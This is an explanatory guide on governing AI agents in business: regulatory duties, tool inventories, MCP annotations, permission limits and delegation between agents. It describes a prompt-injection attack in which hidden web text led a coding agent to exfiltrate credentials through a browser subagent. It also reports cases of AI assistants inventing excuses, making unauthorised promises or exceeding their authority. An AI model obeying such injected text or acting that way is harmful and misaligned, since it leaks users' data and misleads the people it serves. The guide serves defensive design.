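The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, this includes AI agents. MAS guidelines do not have the force of statute, but MAS can consider a bank's failure to follow them when it assesses the bank.

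Financial institutions must keep an inventory of how they use AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) lists the inventory's contents as the systems and models in use, their approved modes of use, the training data involved and the people accountable. Institutions must also assess risk, considering the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have given the system. A bank therefore has to assess each agent's autonomy, and it can state what the agent may do under "approved modes of use". The published accounts don't mention a list of tools or permissions.

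The expectations take effect in two phases, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Sections 3 and 4, which include the inventory and risk assessments, apply from 7 October 2027. Sections 5 and 6, which include controls over the AI life cycle, apply from 7 October 2028. A bank that buys an agent remains accountable for it, and should limit, suspend or replace the service if the bank cannot bring the risks within its own tolerance.

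MAS may issue more specific guidance, as it plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what else is needed for agents. A likely starting point is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published on 3 July 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). Fintech News Singapore says it covers how agents' actions are authorised, when human oversight starts, and what the institution records when an agent makes a consequential decision. The first two correspond closely to decision boundaries and autonomy conditions. SAFR is an industry proposal, so banks don't have to adopt it. Two days after the guidelines came out, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, similarly called for controls on agents' "authority, permissions, identity, accountability and governance"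 (Tan, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*, 2026).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for outside IT services. A hosted agent would probably appear there under its supplier's name, with no list of its tools.

### The United States

Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, with exceptions such as national security systems. Agencies must also write an impact assessment and arrange suitable human oversight for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The inventory lists use cases, and the memorandum does not require a list of the tools within each one. It binds agencies,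 so a retailer would encounter it only as a supplier to the government.

From 1 January 2027, regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency apply to private businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including those on hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare. A business must tell people beforehand how the technology works, give them access to information about its use and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations also require a risk assessment that records the technology's logic, its output and how the business uses that output.

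California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A recruiter who understands the screening agent's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision can take the agent outside these rules. The agent would still be high-risk under the EU AI Act. The retailer therefore needs a precise account of what the recruiter does, because "human in the loop" would not be enough to establish whether the California regulations apply.

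### Similar tools, different duties

The table applies these rules to the two invented agents.

| Rule | Customer-service agent | Applicant-screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from 2 December 2027) | Probably none | Technical documentation and instructions from the provider; assigned overseers, monitoring and logs from the deployer |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (since 2 August 2026) | Notice that the customer is dealing with AI | The same, if it communicates with candidates |
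| GDPR, record of processing | Covers the customer data | Covers the candidate data |
| GDPR, impact assessment | Depends on the risk, and hard to rule out with these tools | Almost certainly required |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Unlikely for payments, arguable for refusals | Applies if it rejects alone or recruiters nearly always follow it |
| California (from 1 January 2027) | Probably none | Notice, access, opt-out or an exception, and a risk assessment, unless a person really decides |

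Five of the six tools are the same type in both agents, so they account for little of the difference. Most of it comes from what is at stake for the person affected.

### Whether duties should follow the use

There are good reasons to tie the duties to use. A person wrongly rejected for a job loses far more than a person who waits an extra day for a $40 refund, even if the agents handling the two cases run almost identical software. The provider also knows the intended purpose before release, whereas the tools may change every few weeks. A rule based on what an agent can access would also be hard to draft. For example, it would require the fullest documentation for a computer-use agent even if the company used it only to book meeting rooms.

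Some agents with ordinary purposes can still do a lot of damage. The customer-service agent pays out close to $1.5 million a year on its own decision and could email customer records to a stranger, yet the AI Act will probably require no technical documentation for it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. This exemption applies regardless of how much access an agent has.

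*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. It also maps particular actions to the laws they trigger. This advice is for complying with existing law and requires no change to the AI Act. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. That is a legal argument rather than a ruling, and it covers only drift that cannot be traced, so a provider that logs each change to the model, tools and permissions has at least a partial answer.

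For personal data, the GDPR largely fills the gap left by use-based duties, because it applies to the customer-service agent whatever its risk class. It doesn't cover the refund tool's main risk, which is to the retailer's own money. The retailer has good reason to document that tool for its own protection, but probably no AI or data-protection law requires it to write down the refund limit.

The approach in Singapore's financial sector seems better suited to agents. Institutions list their AI uses broadly, then scale controls to the possible harm and the autonomy granted. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to have a material adverse effect on the institution, its customers or other stakeholders, as with proofreading emails. The retailer's customer-service agent would be unlikely to meet that test if a bank ran it, because a single bad email could expose a customer's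 records.

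## Listing the tools an agent can use

A tool inventory lists every tool an agent can call, with its permissions and effects. A company usually has to assemble this list from several places. The engineers know which tools they wrote, a supplier may have switched on others, and the accounts behind the tools often permit more than anyone intended. It helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Read the agent's configuration.
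2. Ask each connected tool server what it offers.
3. Check what the agent's credentials permit.
4. Trace what the agent can reach indirectly, through other agents, memory and scheduled jobs.
5. Fill in the same fields for every tool.
6. Look for dangerous combinations.

### Configuration and tool servers

The harness has to give the model a description of each tool, so the harness's configuration shows most of what the agent can call. This includes tools built into a vendor's platform, such as web search or code execution, which may be on by default. Unused tools belong on the list because the agent can still call them. Some will turn out to be unnecessary, and removing those is less work than documenting them. For example, IMDA says a coding assistant with curated access to the latest documentation may not need broad web search.

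Other tools come from outside the harness through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client inside the harness connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, sets out the exchange:

1. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`.
2. The server returns the tools available to that client. Each has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts, and may have labels describing its behaviour.
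3. The model picks a tool on the basis of these descriptions.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

Whoever compiles the inventory can request a server's list of tools without running any of them. They should send the request with the agent's own credential, because a server may return only the tools that the credential permits, and an administrator might get a different list. Long lists arrive in pages, so one request may not be enough. Each entry also needs the server's address, because tool names are unique only within a server and two servers may both offer a tool called `search`.

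One server can add a lot of tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers drawn at random from the official registry and found a median of 8 tools per server and a maximum of 300.

The list can also be too short. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of bugs, includes 19 issues in which tools existed in the code but clients could not find or use them, or received duplicates. An agent can't call a tool that its server fails to offer, but a later bug fix may expose it. For servers that the company wrote itself, the list is worth comparing with the source code.

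### Why a server's labels need checking

MCP has four standard, optional labels for a tool's behaviour, called annotations. A blog post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives their meanings and the defaults that apply when a server leaves them out.

| Label | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
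| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended range of outside parties | True |

The defaults are worst-case values, although clients vary in how strictly they apply them. The labels are only claims by whoever runs the server. A tool labeled read-only can still delete files, so the specification requires clients to distrust labels unless they trust the server. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of tools whose descriptions don't match their code, points out that the mismatch can be an innocent result of documentation drift. An inventory should therefore separate what the server declares from what someone at the company has confirmed by testing.

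Estimates of how common the labels are vary widely. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found them on 325 of 1,856 tools (about 18%). In the random draw from the registry, about 41% of tools had them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers, found the destructive label alone on 65.8%. The samples differ, and these rates are little help in predicting whether a particular server labels its tools. The destructive label also means nothing on a read-only tool, and when the census excluded such cases, the share of all tools with a meaningful destructive label fell to 12.9%.

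Even an accurate label can mislead a risk reviewer. A server could correctly label an email tool as non-destructive, because sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, but nobody can take the email back. A read-only tool that fetches web pages can leak data, because the agent chooses the web address and can put a customer's details in it. The labels were designed mainly to help a client decide when to ask for confirmation, and they don't replace the inventory's own fields.

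### Credentials and indirect reach

The inventory should list the scope of each tool's credential next to the tool's function, because the credential determines what the connected system will accept. For example, the retailer's order look-up tool might sign in with a database account that can also edit orders. The tool has no edit function, so the agent ordinarily can't change an order, but a bug in the tool could make that possible, as could a second tool that let the agent read the stored password. If a credential allows much more than the tool's function requires, that is a reason to issue a narrower one. IMDA recommends permissions that are limited in scope, tied to a time or session, and non-transferable.

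It also helps to list every account and key issued to the agent and find the tool that uses each one. A key that matches no listed tool is either left over or belongs to a tool that someone forgot to list.

An agent can also cause effects through things it doesn't control directly:

- **Other agents.** In one common design, a supervising agent calls specialist agents as tools. The specialists' tools then belong in the supervisor's inventory, since it can have them used on its behalf.
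- **Memory.** If the agent keeps notes between sessions, text that an attacker plants today may influence a different customer's ticket next week. Stored notes can also contain sensitive data from earlier sessions.
- **Scheduled jobs.** An agent that can only add a row to a table may still trigger a payment if another program processes the table every night.

Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's coding tool Antigravity. A web page offering an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. They led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by having a browser subagent visit a malicious site. An inventory that listed the subagent as a single tool, without its access to the open web, would not have shown how the data could leave.

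For complicated systems, IMDA suggests taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through the system. Most business systems are connected, at least indirectly, so a company has to limit how far it traces. It can reasonably stop at the first check that works independently of the agent, such as an employee who reads the case or a payment system that rejects unknown accounts.

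### What to record for each tool

Nine fields cover most of what a reviewer will ask about a tool:

- **Owner:** the person or team that answers for the tool and can change it.
- **Version:** a release number, or a dated copy of the definition if there is none. MCP's tool definitions have no version field.
- **Systems reached:** whether the tool works only in an isolated test environment (a sandbox), inside the company or outside it, and which systems it touches there.
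- **Data classes:** the kinds of data the tool can return or send.
- **Permission:** read, write or execute (run programs), with any limit that the tool itself enforces.
- **Credential:** the account or key the tool uses, and what else uses it.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo a call, and until when. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with an email to an outside party.
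- **Rate limit:** the most the tool can do in a given period.
- **Revocation:** how to cut off access, and what else stops working as a result.

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft profile describes tools along four dimensions: consequence scope, reversibility, authentication and combined risk. Consequence scope is how far the effects of a call can spread, which follows from the systems, data, permission and rate limit fields above. Reversibility has its own field, and authentication depends on the credential. Combined risk depends on what a tool makes possible alongside the agent's other tools, so it can't be assessed from a single row.

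The next two tables complete the inventory for the retailer's agent. All entries are invented. The first covers what each tool can reach.

| Tool | Owner, version | Systems reached | Data classes | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | Orders team, 4.2 | Order database | Names, addresses, purchases | Read |
| Customer records | Customer data team, 2.0 | Customer database | Contact details, purchase history, complaints | Read, for any customer |
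| Web fetch | Outside supplier, definition copied on 1 October 2026 | Public web | Public pages, plus anything in the requested address | Read |
| Email | Customer service systems, 1.7 | Mail server, any outside address | Anything the agent has read | Write |
| Refund | Payments team, 3.1 | Payment system | Order number, amount | Write, up to the order total |
| Hand-off | Customer service systems, 1.2 | Employees' case queue | The ticket and the agent's notes | Write |

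The second table covers how the retailer controls each tool.

| Tool | Credential | Reversible? | Rate limit | How to revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | Its own account, which can also edit orders | Nothing to reverse | 5,000 a day | Disable the account |
| Customer records | Account shared with the weekly sales report | A leak is permanent | 3,000 a day | Change the password, which also stops the report |
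| Web fetch | Supplier's key | A sent request is permanent | 500 a day | Cancel the key |
| Email | Customer service mailbox | No | 2,500 a day | Disable sending for the agent |
| Refund | Its own payment account | Until the nightly payment run | 200 a day | Disable the account |
| Hand-off | Case system account | Yes, an employee can close the case | None | Disable the account, leaving the agent unable to escalate |

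The retailer finds several things to fix when it fills in the tables. The order look-up account should lose its ability to edit orders. The shared account behind the customer records tool is a worse problem, because disabling it would also break the sales report, and someone responding to a leak at night might hesitate to do that. An agent that can't escalate should probably stop taking tickets, so the instructions for revoking access to the hand-off tool ought to cover this.

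The refund tool's rate limit is in the wrong unit, because it counts refunds while the loss is in dollars. If the largest orders are $1,500, then 200 refunds could cost $300,000 in a day, compared with the about $4,000 that the agent usually pays out on its own. Whether that could happen depends on the approval rules and where the retailer enforces them, but a daily limit in dollars would cap the loss even if those rules failed.

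For tools that run over MCP, a company can apply some of these limits in one place. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, HTTP requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise or meter calls by tool without reading the rest of each request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To enforce a dollar limit, the gateway or the refund tool would still have to read the amount.

### Combinations of tools

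Six tools form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, few enough for a reviewer to consider one by one. Thirty tools form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. (For *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three.) A single server with 300 tools would produce about 4.5 million groups of three, too many for anyone to review.

Tagging each tool with a few properties and then looking for dangerous combinations of tags is more practical than reviewing every combination of tools. Three yes-or-no tags on thirty tools require 90 judgements. A thirty-first tool adds three more, whereas reviewing every combination would add 435 new groups of three tools.

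*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three properties to look for when assessing the risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can lose data to a single prompt injection. According to Model Context Protocol, researchers have demonstrated this with a calendar event's description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code.

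In the retailer's agent, the obvious combination is web fetch, customer records and email, the route in the earlier prompt-injection example. Tagging shows that the agent has a bigger problem than this:

- Order look-up and customer records both give access to private data.
- Web fetch brings in untrusted content, but it can also send data out in the addresses it requests, as in the Antigravity attack. Web fetch and customer records are therefore enough for a theft.
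- Customers' own messages are untrusted content, and they reach the model without any tool call.

Because every ticket contains text from a stranger, an agent that can use both a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends data out could be tricked into leaking that data. This agent has two of each, so four of the 15 possible pairs of tools are enough for a theft. Removing web fetch would still leave two of those pairs. The retailer could do more by narrowing permissions so that the records and order tools return data only about the customer who wrote the ticket, email goes only to the address on that customer's account, and web fetch reaches only suppliers' sites. Instructions planted in a ticket could then do little more than make the agent send customers their own data.

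The refund tool has none of these three tags, but a customer could still persuade the agent in a message to give an undeserved refund. The tags are designed for data theft and miss fraud, so the retailer needs a fourth tag for tools that move money. Tagging finds only the kinds of danger someone has thought to name, so with six tools it is worth reading through all 15 pairs as well.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) goes further and proposes assessing an agent by its capabilities, meaning the actions it can carry out autonomously, instead of its individual tools. They point out that many search tools do much the same thing, while a single server for the code-hosting site GitHub enables several actions. Controls written for each tool would be too detailed and soon out of date. Their list of capabilities includes "official communication" and "business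 transactions", which fit the retailer's email and refund tools well.

It makes sense to organize the inventory by tool and tag each tool with its capabilities. In an emergency, a company needs a tool's owner, password and off switch, none of which a capability has. The capability tags help the company choose controls and make agents easier to compare.

### Browsers, command lines and code execution

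A single inventory row for a browser, a command line or a tool that runs arbitrary code is close to useless. For a command line, the accurate entry under "systems reached" might be "anything the computer can connect to". Such a tool also makes the other rows a less reliable guide to what the agent can do. If the retailer's agent could run code with open network access, it might be able to send messages without the email tool, so deleting that tool from the list would make the agent look safer than it is.

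The best response is to document the environment in which the tool runs. Suppose the retailer replaced web fetch with a full browser. The inventory could then describe four limits:

- **Networks:** the browser can load the sites of 12 suppliers, and a firewall blocks everything else.
- **Accounts:** it is not signed in anywhere, and no passwords are stored on the machine.
- **Files:** it can read and write one temporary folder, which the system empties after each ticket.
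- **Spending:** it has no payment card, and paid services stop at $20 a day.

A reviewer can use this description, and an engineer can test each line. It also draws attention to controls that don't depend on the model. Model Context Protocol says a company that needs a guarantee against data leaving should use network controls or a sandbox rather than rely on the protocol's own labels. IMDA suggests running high-risk tasks such as code execution in self-contained environments with limited access to networks and data.

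Documenting the environment works less well when the permitted destinations are open-ended. If one of the 12 sites lets visitors upload files or post comments, the agent can send data out through it and read text written by strangers. Signing the browser in to a supplier's ordering portal would give the agent every function of that account, perhaps including placing orders. Someone would then have to list the portal's functions, which amounts to another tool inventory, and the supplier could add a function at any time without telling the retailer.

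An agent's environment limits which actions are possible, but a reviewer also needs to know the agent's task and instructions to judge which actions are likely. An agent that compares lamp prices and one that negotiates with suppliers could run in identical environments but pose very different risks.

Some agents, such as a research assistant that reads the whole web, need an open environment to be useful. The environment record for such an agent will come close to "anything", but the reviewer can at least see from it that little technical protection exists. The reviewer should then ask whether the agent needs any private data or stored passwords.

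### Tools that change while the agent runs

An MCP server's list of tools may change over time, so an inventory can go out of date even if nobody at the company changes the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes two mechanisms that help clients keep up. Clients can opt in to notices that the list has changed, and each list comes with a time for which the client may treat it as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's own example. These mechanisms update the agent but not the inventory, so a new tool could be available to the model within minutes of appearing on the server and months before anyone adds it to the inventory.

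The simplest protection is to approve a fixed list of tools. The company saves a copy of each tool's definition, and the harness blocks any tool that is new or no longer matches its copy until someone has reviewed it. The inventory has to be machine-readable for this to work. MCP helps because servers return their tool lists as structured data, which a program can compare with the saved copies. A company that runs both the server and the client can also add its own fields, such as owner and data class, in the part of the tool definition that MCP reserves for extra metadata. Off-the-shelf clients won't act on those fields, so the company has to program its own harness to use them.

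Dutta and Moharir's bill of materials for agents is a broader machine-readable list. An ordinary software bill of materials is still useful for tracking the libraries inside each tool. A machine-readable format doesn't make either list more accurate, because a program can compare two descriptions without detecting that both are wrong.

The code behind a tool can change even if its definition stays fixed. For example, the supplier of the retailer's web fetch tool could start storing every requested address without changing the tool's description. A company can pin the exact version of software that runs on its own machines, but for a remote service it has to rely on the contract, notice of changes and repeated tests.

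Some agents also acquire tools themselves, by installing add-ons, writing reusable scripts or creating other agents. A list written in advance can't include these tools, so the inventory has to state the rule for acquiring them. The rule should cover where the tools may come from, which tags they may not have, how long the agent may keep them, and who reviews the log of what it added. The retailer might let its agent add tools from an internal company server as long as those tools can't send data out, read customer records or move money.

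The harness could apply such a rule automatically, but a newly discovered tool comes with only its server's labels, which may be missing or wrong, so the rule should treat an unreviewed tool as having every dangerous tag. If that would block too many useful tools, the agent's tools are effectively open-ended, and the company should document and restrict the agent's environment as it would for an agent with a command line.

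## Writing down what an agent may decide

The retailer's refund tool accepts any amount up to the order total, which in this illustration can be $1,500. To set a decision boundary, the retailer has to state how much the agent may refund and under what conditions. Suppose the head of customer service decides that the agent may refund up to $100 on its own, needs an employee's approval for refunds above $100 and up to $500, and may never refund more than $500.

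### Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions

These rules match the three classes in the World Economic Forum's profile. The agent may take permitted actions on its own, may take conditional actions only after meeting a condition such as approval, and must never take prohibited actions. The playbook's summary table uses "independent" instead of "permitted". "Independent" is arguably the better word, because a conditional action is also permitted once someone approves it.

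The classes apply to actions, and one tool can have actions in all three:

| Tool | Permitted | Conditional | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Read the record of the customer who wrote the ticket | Read the record of another person named on the same order | Read any other record |
| Email | Answer the customer who wrote the ticket | Admit that a product was unsafe | Write to any other address |
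| Refund | Up to $100 | Above $100 and up to $500 | Above $500 |

The customer records tool can still open any customer's record, so these boundaries need technical enforcement as well as a table.

Unlisted actions need a class too, and treating them as prohibited is consistent with the playbook's default of minimum privilege. The agent will then hand over some unusual tickets that it could have settled, but the retailer can use those hand-offs to see which rules are missing.

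Barring the agent from issuing refunds over $500 doesn't remove a customer's right to one. Someone who paid $900 for a faulty table may be entitled to all of it, and an employee can still issue that refund. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that telling shoppers through a chatbot that they have no right to a remedy, or promising them too much, can be misleading conduct under Australian consumer law. The agent should therefore hand these cases to an employee without telling the customer that no refund is due.

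To choose the conditional actions, a company could start from IMDA's advice to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Applied literally, this would cover every email, so employees would have to approve 2,000 a day if each ticket gets one reply. Weighing stakes and reversibility together is more practical. A routine reply is irreversible but usually does little harm if it is wrong, while a wrong $400 refund is expensive unless someone cancels it before the nightly payment run.

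### The register of consequential events

The World Economic Forum also asks for a register of consequential events. Each entry gives the action, why it is consequential, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path. The retailer's register might begin like this, with people's names added to the roles:

| Event | Why it matters | Reversible? | Checkpoint | Approver | Escalation |
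|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $100 | About $4,000 a day in total | Until the nightly payment run | Automatic check of the limits | Head of customer service, for the limits themselves | Refunds team leader, if the check fails |
| Refund above $100 and up to $500 | A larger loss per mistake | Until the nightly payment run | Employee approves before the tool runs | Refunds team leader | Head of customer service, after four hours |
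| Promise of a refund | May bind the company | No | Fixed wording, sent only after the refund tool reports success | Head of customer service, for the wording | Refunds team leader, for any other wording |
| Refusal of a refund | May deny a legal right | Partly, if someone corrects it | Employee decides | Refunds team leader | Head of customer service, after one day |

The small refunds belong in the register even though no employee sees them individually. The playbook allows automated checkpoints that apply fixed rules, but it doesn't explain what an approver does when the check is automatic. The sensible reading is that the approver approves the rule and is accountable for its results.

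Promises need an entry because an agent can commit a company to a payment without using a refund tool. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but a retailer that limits only its refund tool has overlooked an easy and likely way for the agent to create a debt.

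### Wording that someone can test

A tester can't check whether an agent followed the instruction "Handle refunds sensibly", because even two experienced employees could disagree about whether a $150 refund was sensible. An agent may depart further from the intended meaning. Reid and colleagues warn that AI systems interpret tasks in ways a human employee never would, particularly when the instructions leave assumptions unstated. A testable boundary specifies an action, its object, a measurable limit, the period the limit covers, and what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

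A rule about an action should cover every way of achieving the same effect. If the rule defines "refund" as only a card payment, an agent that can issue vouchers could give away $1,000 in store credit without breaking it.

The object is easy to leave vague because the person writing the rule knows what they mean. View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* relays one passenger's account of asking an airline's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The assistant confirmed that her return was still booked, but the refund record she posted listed both flights. The travel blog, guessing from outside the airline, suggests that the system cancelled the whole ticket. The retailer could face the same ambiguity, since "refund the lamp" might mean refunding only the lamp or the whole order.

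A tester can check a measurable limit at its exact boundaries by requesting refunds of $100.00, $100.01, $500.00 and $500.01. The agent should issue the $100.00 refund without approval, send the $100.01 and $500.00 requests for approval, and hand over the $500.01 request. The rule also has to state whether the amount includes tax and delivery.

The document should specify what happens when an agent reaches a limit as carefully as it specifies the limit. "Escalate to a person" sets no deadline for a response. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses, for some hand-offs, to try to connect the customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A tester can check whether a hand-off meets a time limit like this.

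### Limits per refund, per customer and per day

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. If a fault made the agent grant $100 on all 2,000 tickets in a day, the company would pay out $200,000 without any refund breaking the rule. The refund tool's separate limit of 200 refunds a day would, if it worked, cap the total at $20,000, which is still five times the usual payout.

A daily cap of $5,000 on refunds without approval limits the loss and leaves $1,000 of room above the usual $4,000. Whether that is enough depends on how much the daily total varies. Suppose the daily number of refunds follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, and refunds average $40 with a standard deviation of $25. The variance of the daily total is then 100 × (40² + 25²) = 222,500, so the standard deviation is about $470. The cap is a little over two standard deviations above the mean, so refunds would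 reach it through ordinary variation on about six days a year. A cap of $4,200 would interrupt the agent on about one day in three.

The cap should apply to any 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight, an agent that developed a fault at 11.30 p.m. could pay out $5,000 before midnight and another $5,000 soon after. The cap also won't catch a slow fault. An agent that wrongly paid out an extra $900 a day would usually stay below it and cost the retailer about $27,000 a month.

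Splitting a refund gets around the per-refund limit but barely affects the daily cap. A $480 refund needs approval, but the agent could issue five $96 refunds without it. Nine $100 refunds would get around the $500 prohibition. The agent could do this without bad intent, for instance by processing a five-item order one item at a time.

Customers may also keep asking until something works, and AI assistants make that easy. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation by Vals AI in which six assistants tried to recover a fare after the claim deadline. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger couldn't complete her bank's identity checks. Vals AI ran each model only once, with instructions to try everything, so the test doesn't show how common this behaviour is. But a retailer should expect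 to receive the same claim many times in different words. If each message opened a new ticket, a per-ticket limit would reset each time.

Applying the thresholds to each customer's running total addresses splitting. This total is the refund under consideration plus any refunds the customer has received in the past 30 days. The agent acts alone if the total is at most $100, asks for approval if it is above $100 and up to $500, and hands over the case if it is higher. In the example above, the first $96 refund goes through, but the next would bring the total to $192, so the agent must ask an employee for approval.

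This rule makes some honest customers wait. Someone who received $90 for a lamp two weeks ago would need approval for a $20 bulb. The rule also depends on who counts as one customer, because a person with five accounts would get five allowances unless the retailer also matched payment cards or delivery addresses.

"Handle refunds sensibly" has now become four rules:

| Action | Object | Limit | Period | Result |
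|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue any refund, credit or voucher alone | Items on the customer's own order | Customer's total of $100 | Any 30 days | Ask an employee to approve anything above it |
| Issue the same with approval | Items on the customer's own order | Customer's total of $500 | Any 30 days | Hand over the case, without refusing the refund |
| Issue refunds without approval | All customers together | $5,000 | Any 24 hours | Ask for approval of every further refund and alert the head of customer service |
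| Refuse a refund | Any order | None allowed | Always | Hand over the case |

The World Economic Forum suggests similar limits on an agent's running costs, such as a maximum cost per task, because planning loops and repeated tool calls can produce unexpected bills.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the retailer adds a separately authorised payments agent, which the customer-service agent can call when a refund gets complicated. The World Economic Forum's rule is that an invoked agent acts within the intersection of its own permissions and its caller's. For a refund that no employee has approved, the sets might be:

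- Customer-service agent: {read this customer's record, email this customer, refund up to $100}
- Payments agent: {read payment histories, change the card that receives a refund, refund up to $500}
- Payments agent when the customer-service agent calls it: {refund up to $100}

If an employee has approved a $300 refund, the customer-service agent can pass that authority to the payments agent, but only for that order and amount. The request has to include the approval so that the payments agent can verify it.

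*Agent-ZTA* (2026) requires an agent's delegated authority to lie within the intersection of the scopes at every link in a delegation chain of any length. Adding a link can therefore reduce the authority but never increase it.

The rule guards against what security engineers call a confused deputy. This is an agent that has permission for an action and treats a request from an agent without that permission as legitimate. A customer might persuade the customer-service agent to request a $450 refund from the payments agent, whose limit is $500. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised the action.

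Intersection can leave a specialist agent unable to do its job. The payments agent may need a customer's payment history to find the right card, but its caller has no permission to read it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the system obtain a new grant from an independent authority in such cases, instead of treating the access as delegated by the caller. For example, the retailer's payment system could let the payments agent read the history of only the order on the ticket.

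The two records also have to describe permissions in comparable terms. A $100 limit is clearly lower than a $500 limit, and reading one customer's case is clearly narrower than reading all of them. But *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that how permissions are ordered in general still depends on the domain. If one record permitted an agent to "resolve complaints" and another to "make goodwill payments", no program could determine what the two permissions had in common.

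Cumulative limits need a further rule. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires that the combined budgets of all the agents working for one caller not exceed the caller's remaining budget. If the retailer's agent has already refunded $4,200 of its $5,000, it has $800 left, so two payments agents can have $400 each, but not $800 each. They could also share the $800, provided the system checks and deducts each refund in a single step. Otherwise both might see $800 available and refund $600 each, bringing the day's total to $5,400.

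A company's existing login and permission systems may not limit what an agent can decide. *Bounded Agents* (2026) examines delegation standards such as OAuth 2.0 token exchange, which lets one program act for another. These standards can record who acted for whom, but they don't calculate a narrower permission at each step or take account of what an agent has already done.

Sources disagree somewhat about how settled the rule is. *Agent-ZTA* calls the narrowing of authority an established constraint. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) surveys proposals that narrow authority at each step, tie it to a task and keep evidence of the chain, and considers them a design intuition shared by a small number of early sources. Both can be right, because the principle is simple but the methods for applying it to agents are new. A company has good reason to adopt the rule in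 its records now, but should not expect other companies' agents to follow it.

### When the other agent belongs to another company

A company can work out which deals both agents are permitted to make only if it has both agents' permissions, and companies rarely see each other's. Suppose the retailer's agent returns broken lamps to a supplier, whose agent offers a $300 credit if the retailer gives up all further claims. The retailer's record prohibits its agent from giving up claims, and the supplier's record limits credits to $200. The two agents could agree on a deal that neither company authorised, and neither company could tell that the other's agent had exceeded its authority.

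The World Economic Forum describes such mismatches between buyer and vendor agents as an emerging problem and offers no general solution. It suggests that agents may eventually need an "agent passport" with verifiable claims about their authority.

Authority can also change while agents negotiate. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of bargaining. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another company, the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The record should therefore require the agent to check its authority when it commits to a deal.

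Their report suggests several measures that companies can agree on in advance:

- shared definitions of terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment"
- a structured confirmation of the terms from both agents before a deal
- a clearance period during which either company can intervene
- signed logs from each company, which an investigator can join together later.

Without such an agreement, the retailer can document only its own side. The safest entry would prohibit the agent from making binding commitments to other companies' agents. If the retailer wants to allow some, it should set a maximum value and name the person who confirms each deal.

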